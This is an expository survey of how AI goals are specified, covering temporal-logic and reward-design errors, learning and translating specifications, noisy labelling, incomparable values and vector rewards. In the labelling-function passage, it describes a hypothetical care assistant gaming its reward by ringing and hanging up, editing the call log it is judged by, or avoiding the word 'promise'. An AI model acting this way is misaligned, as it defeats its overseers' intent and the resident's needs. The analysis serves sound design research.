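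Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can tell if a specification guarantees the result they want. Of the 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. Participants saw positions in a game of capture the flag, each with a signal temporal logic specification for the blue team's movements, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plans could lose, or no plan could meet it.

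On average, participants got 45% of their 30 cases right. Half of the specifications in the full set were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to approve specifications. When a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that they may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. A relative of the resident could make the same mistake when checking whether the promise formula guarantees a daily call to the daughter. She could easily picture a day when the assistant promises to call and does, and overlook that the formula also allows a day with no promise and no call.

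Siu and colleagues also showed some specifications as indented English or as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but neither format made a significant difference to accuracy. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. These results weaken a common argument for logical specifications, that people can inspect them. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none of those papers had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

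*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning, a teaching method in which people work through problems themselves. It reports an average accuracy of 65%, but participants without active learning did about as well as those with it, so the method doesn't explain the higher score.

Examples of behaviour that satisfies a formula might help more. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates such examples so that users can compare them with what they meant. For the promise formula, the tool might produce a day on which nothing happens, which would show the relative that the formula doesn't require a call. The researchers found the tool useful even with their background in logic, but they were reporting their own experience and did not test this in an experiment.

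### Errors in hand-written rewards

People also make many mistakes when they write rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 expert practitioners to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. The experts chose the learning algorithm, its settings and the reward. Of the experts, 53% wrote rewards that failed to encode the task, so the policy that earned the most reward was not the one they intended, and 68% fitted their rewards too closely to their chosen algorithm or settings.

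A correct reward would give the agent 1 for every step on which it isn't hungry. But agents learn slowly from such a reward, so designers often add rewards for progress. Booth and colleagues found that experts usually used the reward to rate how good each situation is, whereas the algorithm adds the rewards up.

For example, a designer might give a reward of 1 for being fed, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. Suppose the agent takes five steps from the water to the food, eats for ten steps, and walks back thirsty for five. It earns 14.5 in 20 steps, or about 0.73 per step. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it is not thirsty on about nine steps in ten and earns about 0.8 per step. So the best policy under this reward is never to eat, although each number looks sensible on its own.

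The evidence doesn't show whether formulas are easier or harder to write correctly than rewards. Greenman's 47% can't be compared directly with Booth's 53%, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of people. Greenman and colleagues also tested isolated sentences, whereas the experts in Booth's study had to get a whole learning system to work. None of these experiments asked the same people to express the same goal both ways, and none tested how well people write reward machines.

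One possible advantage of reward machines is that software can safely shape the reward from the machine itself, which gives designers less reason to add intermediate rewards of their own. Designers often make such adjustments. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of the 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight driving projects whose authors described their process also used trial and error.

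Other methods could reduce or catch mistakes in rewards. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that vector rewards let people choose from a set of finished policies without first stating how the objectives trade off. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's own. The measure is unreliable if the ranking she gives doesn't reflect her actual preferences.

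### Inferring formulas and machines from behaviour

A designer can have software infer a formula from examples instead of writing one. The software typically receives traces marked as good or bad and searches for a formula that is true of the good traces and false of the bad ones. Demonstrations are harder to learn from because they usually include only good traces.

Suppose the software watches a human carer on two days, with steps at nine, noon, four, five and six. On the first day she promises at nine to ring the daughter, and rings at four. On the second she neither promises nor rings. All four formulas below are true on both days, but they disagree about days that the software hasn't seen:

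| Formula | Promises at nine, rings at noon | Promises at nine, rings at six | Rings at noon without promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(p → (¬d U c)): ring before the deadline | true | false | true |
| G(p → F c): ring eventually | true | true | true |
| G(p → X X c): ring two steps after promising | false | false | true |
| ¬c W p: never ring before promising | true | true | false |

Many other formulas fit the two observed days. If any of the three propositions could be true at any step, there would be 8⁵ = 32,768 possible days, and 2³²⁷⁶⁶ sets of days would include the two observed ones. For each of these sets, some LTL formula is true on exactly the days in that set.

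Further demonstrations help only if they satisfy some candidate specifications and violate others. A reliable carer never rings late, so watching her can't show whether the rule is "ring before the deadline" or "ring eventually".

The software therefore needs another criterion for choosing between formulas. If the criterion is shortness, it will choose "ring eventually" over "ring before the deadline", and a formula that is always true over both. Kasenberg and colleagues' comparison with random behaviour rules out formulas that are always true, but on its own it favours rules that are too strict. Random behaviour rarely includes a call exactly two steps after a promise, so a rule requiring one would score better than the correct rule.

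The search can also take a long time. Rahmani and Fu (2025) note in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* that even deciding whether an automaton with at most *k* states can separate a given set of good traces from a set of bad ones is NP-hard. They prove that learning a possibly incomplete ranking of temporal goals from comparisons is also NP-hard.

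Asking people questions can resolve some of the ambiguity. Rahmani and Fu describe an earlier method by Shah and colleagues in which the learner asks whether a trace meets the specification, or which of two traces is better. In the carer's case, the answer to "Would it be all right to ring at six?" would decide between the first two formulas. But the learner can generate that question only if both formulas are already among its candidates.

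Agents can also learn reward machines by looking for one that explains the rewards or successes they have observed. This doesn't tell a designer what to reward, because something must already supply the rewards. An agent that has never broken a promise also has no evidence of what should happen if it breaks one.

### Translating from English

Language models can write both temporal formulas and reward machines. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier systems including nl2spec, which translates English into temporal logic interactively, and ARM-FM, which generates reward machines and code for the labelling function.

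Parac and colleagues had a language model produce propositions and a reward machine for each of 12 English instructions, ten times each. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to machines written by experts, and the other six were malformed. When they supplied the propositions, all 120 machines matched the experts' versions.

These results are better than those of the researchers in Greenman's study, but the tasks are not comparable. One instruction was "Pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball, in that order", which describes the machine almost step by step. A model would have to infer much more from "Keep your promises". Software can also detect a malformed machine, but a formula missing its "always" is still syntactically valid, so a syntax check would not catch the error in its meaning.

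A person could check the model's translation, and Greenman's results suggest that this is easier than writing the formula. But participants in the capture-the-flag study tended to approve specifications they should have rejected. A model that usually translates correctly might make users even less careful.

### The labelling function

Parac and colleagues also replaced the hand-built labelling function. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, looked at pictures of the environment and decided which propositions were true. In a simulated scene with a robot arm, its accuracy varied greatly:

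| Proposition | Frames in which it is true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The cube is in the drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% |
| The drawer is unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| The window is unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% |
| The drawer is open | 31.9% | 74.6% |
| The window is fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% |

For the open window, the model did worse than a detector that always answers no, which would be right 63.9% of the time.

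Even a low error rate can be a problem in a system that runs all day. Suppose the care assistant's software checks once a minute whether a call has taken place, and wrongly reports one 2% of the time. It will make about ten such errors between nine and five. The first false report after a promise moves the reward machine from Outstanding to Clear, and the assistant no longer has any reason to ring.

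To limit the damage, Parac and colleagues keep a probability for each machine state. Suppose a promise is outstanding and there is a 10% chance of a real call at this step. If the detector reports 95% of real calls and also reports a call in 5% of the cases where there was none, the probability that a reported call is real is

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68.

The machine is then in Clear with probability 0.68 and in Outstanding with probability 0.32. A reward of 1 for keeping the promise becomes 0.68.

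Parac and colleagues trained policies with this method, using the reward machines written by experts. The robot opened both the drawer and the window in 98% of attempts, compared with 59% when the machine treated every label as correct. It closed and locked them in only 53% of attempts, compared with 97% with perfect labels. Reward machines still helped a great deal. The robot put the cube in the drawer in 87% of attempts, while no method without a machine succeeded in more than 6%.

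The calculation assumes that the detector's error rates don't depend on what the agent does, but training can make this false. A detector that is wrong once in a hundred ordinary cases may be wrong every time about one unusual behaviour, and the agent will learn that behaviour if it earns the reward more easily. If *c* becomes true whenever a call connects, the assistant can ring and hang up immediately. If the labelling function reads a call log that the assistant can edit, the assistant doesn't need to ring at all. The assistant can also avoid making *p* true by saying "I'll see what I can do" instead of "I promise". In all three cases, the resulting trace satisfies the promise formula.

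A designer could require a conversation of at least two minutes, but that would not capture the purpose of the call. If the resident wanted her daughter to know about a fall, a long chat about the weather would not keep the promise in spirit. The designer could instead use the proposition "the daughter knows about the fall", which covers only this promise, or "the promise has been kept in spirit", which covers every promise but leaves all the difficult judgments to the detector. If the detector is a large neural network, people can inspect the three states of the reward machine without learning much about what the assistant counts as keeping its word.

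*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests a different way to treat a specification that may be wrong. The agent takes the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. It then avoids risks in new situations, where the reward may be misleading. Booth and colleagues see their findings as support for this approach.

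The same reasoning could apply to propositions. In the situations the designer considered, a connected call always meant that the daughter got the news, so the formula is evidence that the designer wanted both. When the assistant reaches voicemail, the call has connected, but the assistant can't be sure the daughter has heard anything. An assistant unsure which of the two mattered would leave a message and keep trying until five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their method can reduce the side effects of badly specified rewards, but they tested it on rewards, not on temporal formulas or labelling functions.

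## Values that cannot always be ranked

An assistant that treats its instructions as evidence, as in inverse reward design, assumes that the designer wants something definite, which it only has to discover. That assumption seems right for the voicemail case but may be wrong for the care plans. The resident might hesitate between plan I (8,3), which gives her more independence, and plan S (3,8), which is safer, because she hasn't yet worked out which is better for her, or because there is no answer to work out.

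### Four things that look alike

Several different situations can leave someone unable to name the better plan or unable to say how two values trade off:

- *Incommensurable values*: independence and safety have no common scale, so nothing fixes how much of one makes up for losing some of the other.
- *Incomparable options*: neither I nor S is better, and they aren't equally good either.
- *Indifference*: the resident regards I and S as equally good.
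- *Ignorance*: one plan is better, or they are equally good, but she doesn't know which.

Writers don't use these words consistently. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) calls the uses of "incommensurable" a "jumble of loosely related ideas".

Incommensurable values don't always make options incomparable. Plan I+ (9,3) is better than plan I whether or not the two values share a scale. Someone might also hold that any gain in safety outweighs any amount of independence. James Griffin called this kind of "trumping" a form of incommensurability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that it is compatible with a complete ranking.

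A painful choice doesn't prove incomparability either. Griffin observed that a good can be irreplaceable even when the alternative is clearly better. The resident may miss her walks under plan S and still be sure that S is right for her.

### The small-improvement argument

Leonard Savage hinted at the main argument for incomparability in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Applied to the care plans, the argument is:

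1. Neither I nor S is better than the other.
2. I+ is better than I.
3. I+ is not better than S.
4. Therefore, I and S are not equally good.

If I and S were equally good, anything better than I would also be better than S. I+ would then be better than S, which contradicts premise 3. So I and S are not equally good. Together with premise 1, this rules out all three usual relations: better, worse and equally good.

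Premise 2 is secure because I+ has more independence than I and no less safety. Premises 1 and 3 rest on judgments about the case. A resident torn between I and S would probably still be torn if plan I included one more outing a week. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* considers variants with much larger improvements, which look more promising because a large improvement to one option should break a near-tie.

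### Incomparability or parity

Raz concludes that such options are incomparable and that reason permits choosing either. He also argues that some goods depend on people refusing to compare them. Most people would be indignant if offered money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz claims that someone who puts money and a spouse's companionship on one scale isn't capable of that kind of companionship. He doesn't infer that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's argument seems to make incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

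Chang accepts that neither plan need be better and that they need not be equally good. But this makes them incomparable only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she calls this assumption the *Trichotomy Thesis* and rejects it, proposing a fourth relation, *parity*. Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and it seems wrong to call them equally creative, but she thinks we can still compare them, as being on a par.

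She argues for this in small steps. Suppose we lower plan I's independence score one point at a time, from (8,3) to (3,3). Plan S (3,8) is clearly better than (3,3), so the two are comparable. Chang holds that when two options are very different, a small change in one dimension cannot make them go from comparable to incomparable. So if we add the points back one at a time, S must remain comparable with (4,3), (5,3) and so on up to plan I. If none of the usual three relations holds between S and I, some other relation must.

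This resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Pareto dominance also makes Chang's principle look doubtful. S dominates (3,3) but not (4,3), so adding one point to the first coordinate leaves the pair unranked. Anyone who treats unranked options as incomparable has to reject the principle at the first step.

### Vagueness

John Broome and others think the difficulty of ranking some values comes from the word "better", which may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. Some people are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, but counting hairs won't settle the cases in between.

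If independence has a weight of w and safety a weight of 1−w, plan I scores 3 + 5w, I+ scores 3 + 6w, and S scores 8 − 5w. I and S tie only at w = 0.5, where I+ scores 6 and S scores 5.5, so no precise weight makes premises 1 and 3 true together. If the meaning of "better" allows any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, it is indeterminate whether I+ is better than S, and people may mistake this for I+ not being better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) criticizes the argument for failing to distinguish incomparability from such indeterminacy.

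Broome also argues that vagueness and incomparability can't coexist. Suppose we improve plan I little by little until it is clearly better than S, passing through a range of plans that are incomparable with S. The upper end of that range should be vague, so for some plan near it, it should be false that S is better and indeterminate whether the plan is better. But Broome's *collapsing principle* says that if it is false that S is better than the plan, and not false that the plan is better than S, then the plan is better than S. This removes the indeterminacy, so the range has to end at a sharp point. Broome finds it more plausible that there is only vagueness and no incomparable range.

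The argument depends on the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to it. Someone who believes in incomparability has little reason to accept the principle. At the edge of the range, the open question is whether the plan is better than S or incomparable with it, and knowing that S isn't better than the plan doesn't answer that. A simpler argument for Broome's side is that everybody already accepts vagueness, so if vagueness explains the hard cases, we don't need incomparability or parity as well.

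### A hidden ranking

According to the epistemic view, which Forrester defended in 2022, the plans have a ranking that we don't know. Similarly, you can't tell which of two large jars of mixed coins is worth more, even after adding a penny to one, although each has an exact value. The resident could be hesitating for the same reason. Her hesitation shows that she doesn't regard the plans as equally good, but one could still be better than the other.

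The comparison with coins is less convincing once she has lived under both plans for a year and still can't rank them. With the coins, we know the missing fact is how many there are, but a defender of the epistemic view has to explain what she still doesn't know about the plans.

Regan (1997) and Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) defended universal comparability on the ground that our concepts or language rule out incomparability. One argument for this is that all comparatives follow the same logic: of any two things, one must be at least as good, as tall or as heavy as the other. Ordinary speech offers some support. If someone says that plan I isn't as good as plan S, we take her to mean that S is better. On Raz's account, her statement could be true even if S isn't better.

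But this argument doesn't show *which* plan is better, and the answer may still be vague or unknown. The argument is also about the word "better", not about what people prefer. Even if one plan is better, the resident may still have a preferential gap, meaning that she neither prefers one plan to the other nor is indifferent between them.

### What each view means for the representation

If the resident is merely ignorant, the assistant can use ordinary utilities with probabilities attached. Suppose the right weight for independence is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7:

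| | w = 0.3 | w = 0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan I | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Plan I+ | 4.8 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Plan S | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

An assistant that maximises the average is indifferent between I and S and prefers I+ to S. This is reasonable if there is a correct weight. The assistant also has a reason to ask more questions, because the answers could reveal that weight.

The averages depend on the units, however. Doubling every utility in the w = 0.7 column leaves the ranking in that column unchanged, but it raises plan I's average to 8.75 and plan S's only to 7.75. So a probability distribution over utilities is enough only if somebody has also fixed a common unit.

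If the gap is real, no correct weight exists, and the average ranks plans that have no ranking. Spizzirri (2026) takes this view of AI alignment in *The Specification Trap*, drawing on Isaiah Berlin's claim that fundamental values have no common measure. He writes that "there is no right weighting to know", in which case more data about the resident would not help the assistant find the right weight. But Spizzirri largely assumes Berlin's claim, and having several values doesn't by itself make options incomparable.

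A real gap requires a representation that can leave pairs unranked. One way is to keep both columns of the table and rank a pair only when the columns agree. I+ then ranks above I, while S is unranked against both, as in the small-improvement argument.

The same two columns also suit Broome's view, with each column as one permissible way of making "better" precise. They suit parity too, if Wlodek Rabinowicz is right that two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. A designer who wanted to record whether two plans were on a par or incomparable in Chang's stricter sense would need an extra label. An assistant that acts only on rankings shared by all the columns has to store the same information whether Raz, Chang or Broome is right, but it makes a large difference whether the gap is due to ignorance.

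### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Experimenters usually observe choices, and people with a preferential gap still choose if they have to. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, therefore gave people a way to avoid choosing. Their 55 participants made 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Drawing a ball of the participant's chosen colour won €15. The first urn had a known mix, which changed by five balls from one choice to the next, and the second had an unknown mix that stayed the same. Participants could instead say they were indifferent and let a fair random device pick the urn.

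Someone who attaches a single value to the unknown urn should be indifferent at most once. After excluding participants who had made plainly inferior choices, such as turning down a certain win, Cettolin and Riedl found that 48% of the remaining 35 chose the random device at least twice. When a sure payment of €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, 90% of the 40 participants they analysed used the device at most once, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the repeated choices.

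But some people may simply like to randomise, for instance as a hedge against a bad urn. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added a task to separate these explanations. Among participants with the unusual pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest behaved in a way that fitted both explanations. About half of all participants showed the pattern, so roughly a quarter of all participants were clearer cases of incompleteness.

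In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people say that they didn't know how they ranked two options. In their main sample, 639 online participants compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each of 50 comparisons, they could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer that they didn't know. Software ignored the "don't know" answers and used the rest to work out which other gambles each person would like, which determined their payment. Participants therefore had some reason to answer "don't know" when they were unsure.

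Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only 2–3% of the total. People seemed to distinguish not knowing from being indifferent. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People also answered "don't know" more often when the gambles had very different payoffs, and "the same" more often when the gambles were similar.

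The experiment is less successful at separating a real gap from ignorance. Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs from another 200 participants, and the share who said "don't know" at least once rose to 76%. This suggests that people use the answer sensibly, but also that they use it when they lack information. Uncertainty about the odds isn't the main explanation, since 37% still gave the answer at least once when they knew the probabilities. But these participants may have been unsure of their own attitude to risk, as a defender of the epistemic view would expect.

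Nielsen and Rigotti also had participants make the same comparisons without the last two answers. In 14% of the cases where someone had stated a strict preference, the forced choice went the other way. 95% of participants reversed at least one preference, which Nielsen and Rigotti interpret as hidden incompleteness. The 95% figure is weak evidence because each person had stated about 45 strict preferences. If each preference had an independent 7% chance of being reversed by mistake, about 96% of people would reverse at least one. The reversals did cluster on the comparisons where other participants said "don't know", but people also make more mistakes on hard questions.

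Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, point out another problem: participants could not tell the software that they would rather randomise than have either gamble. In their own experiment, people bet on which of two shapes was larger and could mix the two bets. When asked what chance of winning they considered as good as each bet, they could give a range instead of a single number. Many choices fitted ordinary expected utility. Those that didn't were often inconsistent even with a very general class of complete preferences that includes preferences for hedging.

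That is better evidence of incompleteness, but it is about beliefs. Everyone in the experiment wanted the larger shape and only had trouble judging which it was. With the urns, too, people were uncertain about the odds. Nielsen and Rigotti did find gaps that seem to come from people's tastes, but only in their attitudes to risking money. No one in these experiments had to trade independence against safety, so the 2–3% figure is little guide to how often a care assistant would meet a gap.

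Preferences may violate the standard axiom of transitivity as well as completeness. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports both violations together in choices under uncertainty. A set of utility functions that ranks two options only when all the functions agree can leave options unranked, but it can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

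## Vector-valued rewards and utilities

One way to leave plan I and plan S unranked is to keep several utility functions and rank two options only when every function puts them in the same order. Economists have worked out which preferences this method can represent. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is a *vector reward*, which has one number for each value, such as independence or safety.

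### Utility theory without completeness

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that doesn't assume every pair of options is comparable. A single function u can still represent incomplete preferences in one direction, with A having higher expected utility than B whenever the resident strictly prefers A to B. For the care plans, this requires u(I+) > u(I) and u(S+) > u(S). But u also orders or ties I and S, which she doesn't rank, so nobody can tell from u alone which comparisons are hers and which result from using numbers.

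Aumann (1964) published a correction under the same title because one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as they do when each option has a finite list of expected scores. It also holds under a stronger continuity assumption.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a whole set U of utility functions, which makes it possible to recover the gaps. For any two lotteries p and q,

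p ≿ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the average of u under p. This is a *multi-utility representation*. It exists if the preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, with continuity in the following form: if p₁, p₂, … approach p, q₁, q₂, … approach q, and each pₙ is at least as good as qₙ, then p is at least as good as q.

Dubra and colleagues proved this for outcomes that form a compact metric space, such as all pairs of scores from 0 to 10. They left open whether it also holds for lotteries with finitely many possible results drawn from an arbitrary set of outcomes. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) shows that it holds if the set is countable but can fail if it is not, an exception that does not affect an assistant with four care plans.

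Different sets can represent the same preferences. If U contains only the independence and safety scores, adding a weighted average such as 0.6 × independence + 0.4 × safety leaves the preferences unchanged, because the average never falls when neither score does. Requiring both scores to agree is therefore the same as requiring every weighted average to agree, including one that puts 99.9% of the weight on independence.

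Many people would find that too cautious. A plan T (7,7) doesn't dominate plan I (8,3), because it scores one point lower on independence. But if the resident can rule out weights on independence below 0.3 or above 0.7, plan I scores between 4.5 and 6.5 while T always scores 7, so she can rank T above I. She still can't rank I against S. A set of utilities can leave more or fewer pairs of plans unranked, and dominance on the raw scores leaves the most.

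Including independence alone in U is a problem because it ties S (3,8) with S+ (3,9), so an agent that maximised it might choose S when S+ was available, although the resident strictly prefers S+. *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno, 2017) strengthens the theorem so that every function in U respects every strict preference. For the care plans, U could contain all the weighted averages that give both scores positive weight. An agent that maximises any one of these never chooses a dominated plan.

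Leonetti also gives a looser representation that drops transitivity and continuity and uses several sets of utility functions. A is at least as good as B if each set contains at least one function that assigns A at least as much utility as B. With three functions grouped into the three possible pairs, this amounts to majority voting, which can produce cyclic preferences.

### Dominance and scalarisation

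Pareto dominance ranks I+ above I and S+ above S. In each of the other four pairs, one plan has more independence and the other more safety, so dominance leaves them unranked. This reproduces the small-improvement pattern without any extra rule. If the assistant discards the dominated plans, I+ and S+ remain.

Dominance ranks fewer pairs of options as the number of values grows. If scores are independent and never tie, one of two random options dominates the other with probability 2^(1−d), where d is the number of values. This probability is 1/2 for two values and 1/512 for ten. Vamplew and colleagues note that an agent based on Schwartz's theory of basic human values would need ten objectives, while most research on vector rewards considers only two to four.

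A designer who needs a decision usually adds a *scalarisation*, a function f that turns the vector into one number. Any choice of f makes the ranking complete again. A vector reward therefore allows for incomparable options if the agent compares vectors by dominance alone, but not if it uses a scalarisation.

Some scalarisations don't need a common unit. Vamplew and colleagues describe one, *Nash social welfare*, which researchers have proposed for combining the utilities of several stakeholders. It multiplies the scores and, when there are two, takes the square root. Doubling every safety score leaves the ranking unchanged, although each scale still needs a meaningful zero. But I+ and S+ both get √27, about 5.2, so the rule treats them as equally good, while the resident has said only that she can't rank them.

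### Ways of choosing from a vector

Suppose there is also a compromise plan, C (5,5), under which the resident goes out with a companion. Common rules then lead to different choices:

| Rule | Choice | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with weight w on independence | I+ if w > 0.5, S+ if w < 0.5 | One exchange rate applies at every level of both scores |
| Highest minimum score | C | A point of independence is comparable with a point of safety |
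| Most independence, with safety of at least 5 | C | Safety has a definite cut-off |
| Safety first, independence as a tie-breaker | S+ | No gain in independence makes up for any loss of safety |
| Keep every undominated plan | I+, S+ and C | Somebody will choose later |

Weighted sums are popular because they turn the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. But C is not the best plan under any weight w. It always scores 5, while I+ scores 3 + 6w and S+ scores 9 − 6w, and the higher of these is never below 6. A fair coin toss between I+ and S+ has expected scores of (6,6), which beats C on both. Someone who would rather have a moderate plan for certain than gamble on two extremes can't express that preference with a weighted sum of the scores.

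A threshold can select C, but the result may depend heavily on where the designer sets it. If the minimum for safety rises from 5 to 5.1, C no longer qualifies, so the assistant must choose S or S+ and the resident loses two points of independence.

The last rule leads to *multi-policy* learning, in which the agent learns a set of policies, each suited to a different trade-off, and stakeholders choose among them. This needs more training, and it works only if somebody is available and able to choose.

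### Why a lexicographic order has no utility function

The rule that puts safety first is a lexicographic order. It is complete and transitive, but no real-valued utility function can represent it if the scores can take any real value from 0 to 10.

Suppose such a function u existed. For any safety level s, the plan (1,s) is better than (0,s), so u(1,s) is greater than u(0,s) and some fraction lies between them. If t is a higher safety level than s, then (0,t) is better than (1,s), so the interval from u(0,t) to u(1,t) lies entirely above the interval for s, and the two intervals share no fractions. Every safety level would therefore need its own fraction. But all fractions can be arranged in a numbered list, while the safety levels, which are the real numbers from 0 to 10, can't be, so u cannot exist.

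If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the formula 11 × safety + independence ranks all certain outcomes correctly, but it fails for lotteries. For example, plan A is certain to score 5 for safety and 10 for independence. Plan B scores 0 for independence, with a 99% chance of scoring 5 for safety and a 1% chance of scoring 6. Plan B's expected safety is 5.01, so it ranks first in a lexicographic order of expected scores. The formula ranks it second, with an expected value of about 55 against 65 for plan A.

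Giving safety strict priority over independence would mean giving up ten points of independence for a 1% chance of one extra point of safety, which few people would do. On a continuous scale, two options almost never tie exactly on safety, so independence would almost never count. A designer can soften this by giving safety priority only up to a threshold. The continuity axiom rules out strict priority, so the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, which assumes continuity, doesn't cover it.

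### Before or after taking the average

When outcomes are uncertain, a designer can apply f to each outcome and then take the average, or average the vectors first and then apply f. For a weighted sum, the order makes no difference. For most other rules it does. Let f be the lower of two scores, and toss a fair coin between (1,0) and (0,1):

- f first, then the average: ½ × min(1,0) + ½ × min(0,1) = 0.
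- The average first, then f: min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5.

Researchers call these quantities the *expected scalarised return* and the *scalarised expected return*. If the coin toss settles the resident's care permanently, she gets one extreme or the other, and 0 describes her prospects better. A company that looks after a thousand residents and reports only average scores might prefer the scalarised expected return, although the coin toss would leave every resident with nothing on one of the two values.

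The choice also determines which axioms the preferences satisfy. Applying f to each outcome gives an ordinary utility function, so the independence axiom holds. Applying f to expected scores can violate the axiom, as when the resident prefers a coin toss between plans I and S to either plan.

A third option is to apply f at every step, but Vamplew and colleagues warn against this for non-linear rules. Suppose the daily scores add up and the assistant follows plan I one day and plan S the next. The accumulated scores are (11,11), so the lower score is 11. Two days of plan I give (16,6), with a lower score of 6. But the lower score on any single day is 3 under either plan, so an assistant that applied f every day would get a total of 6 both ways and see no advantage in alternating. The assistant has to remember the running totals to see the advantage, so a vector of values can create the same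 need for memory as a promise.

### Is scalar reward enough?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward is sufficient to explain and produce intelligence. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) accept that reward maximisation can drive intelligent behaviour, but argue that a single-number reward is not sufficient.

Silver and his co-authors propose that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence develop because they help an agent earn reward in a complex environment. On this view, researchers don't need a separate objective for each ability. "Scalar Reward Is Not Enough", a reply to their paper, claims that a scalar reward can't account for some aspects of biological and computational intelligence. The fact that animals have several drives, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, doesn't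 settle the matter, because a brain might combine them into one quantity before it acts. De Font-Reaulx, who thinks the brain uses a basic currency of subjective value, would agree with Silver on this point.

The two papers also disagree about what a scalar can express. Silver and his co-authors say that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They are clearly right about weighted combinations, but proofs by Pitis and by Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward often can't represent the other two. Silver and his co-authors can answer that the reward may depend on the agent's whole history, so that any f applied to each trajectory's accumulated scores becomes a scalar reward. That answer doesn't cover rules that apply f to expected scores, or preferences that leave some options unranked.

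A more practical consideration is that preferences change. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent with a set of policies can switch as soon as a stakeholder's preferences change, whereas an agent with a single scalar objective has to train again. This is a good reason to learn about the objectives separately, but it doesn't show that anyone's preferences at a given moment need a vector to represent them.

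The last disagreement is about safety. *Reward is enough* suggests that powerful agents trained to maximise reward could be a route to artificial general intelligence. The reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, argues that scalar rewards would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour even if this worked. A separate safety score lets designers monitor safety and set a limit on it, but it can't protect a value they forgot to include. The main claim of *Reward is enough* is about intelligence, and a highly capable agent with a harmful goal would be consistent with it, so the reply's safety argument mostly doesn't address that claim.

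### Language models with several objectives

Developers want language models to be helpful, harmless and concise, but these goals often conflict. A common method is to train a separate reward model for each objective from human judgments, then fine-tune the language model on a weighted sum of their scores. Vamplew and colleagues cite one system with separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, and another that trades off 19 objectives. Each reward model gives every answer a single number, so any two answers can be compared on that objective.

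#### Weights that don't deliver the balance

Choosing the weights doesn't directly determine how the trained model behaves. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained small open models to give accurate, concise and clear answers to mathematical problems. They compared nine existing methods of combining objectives with their own new method. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine existing methods improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a slightly larger and newer model, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives with the same training procedure.

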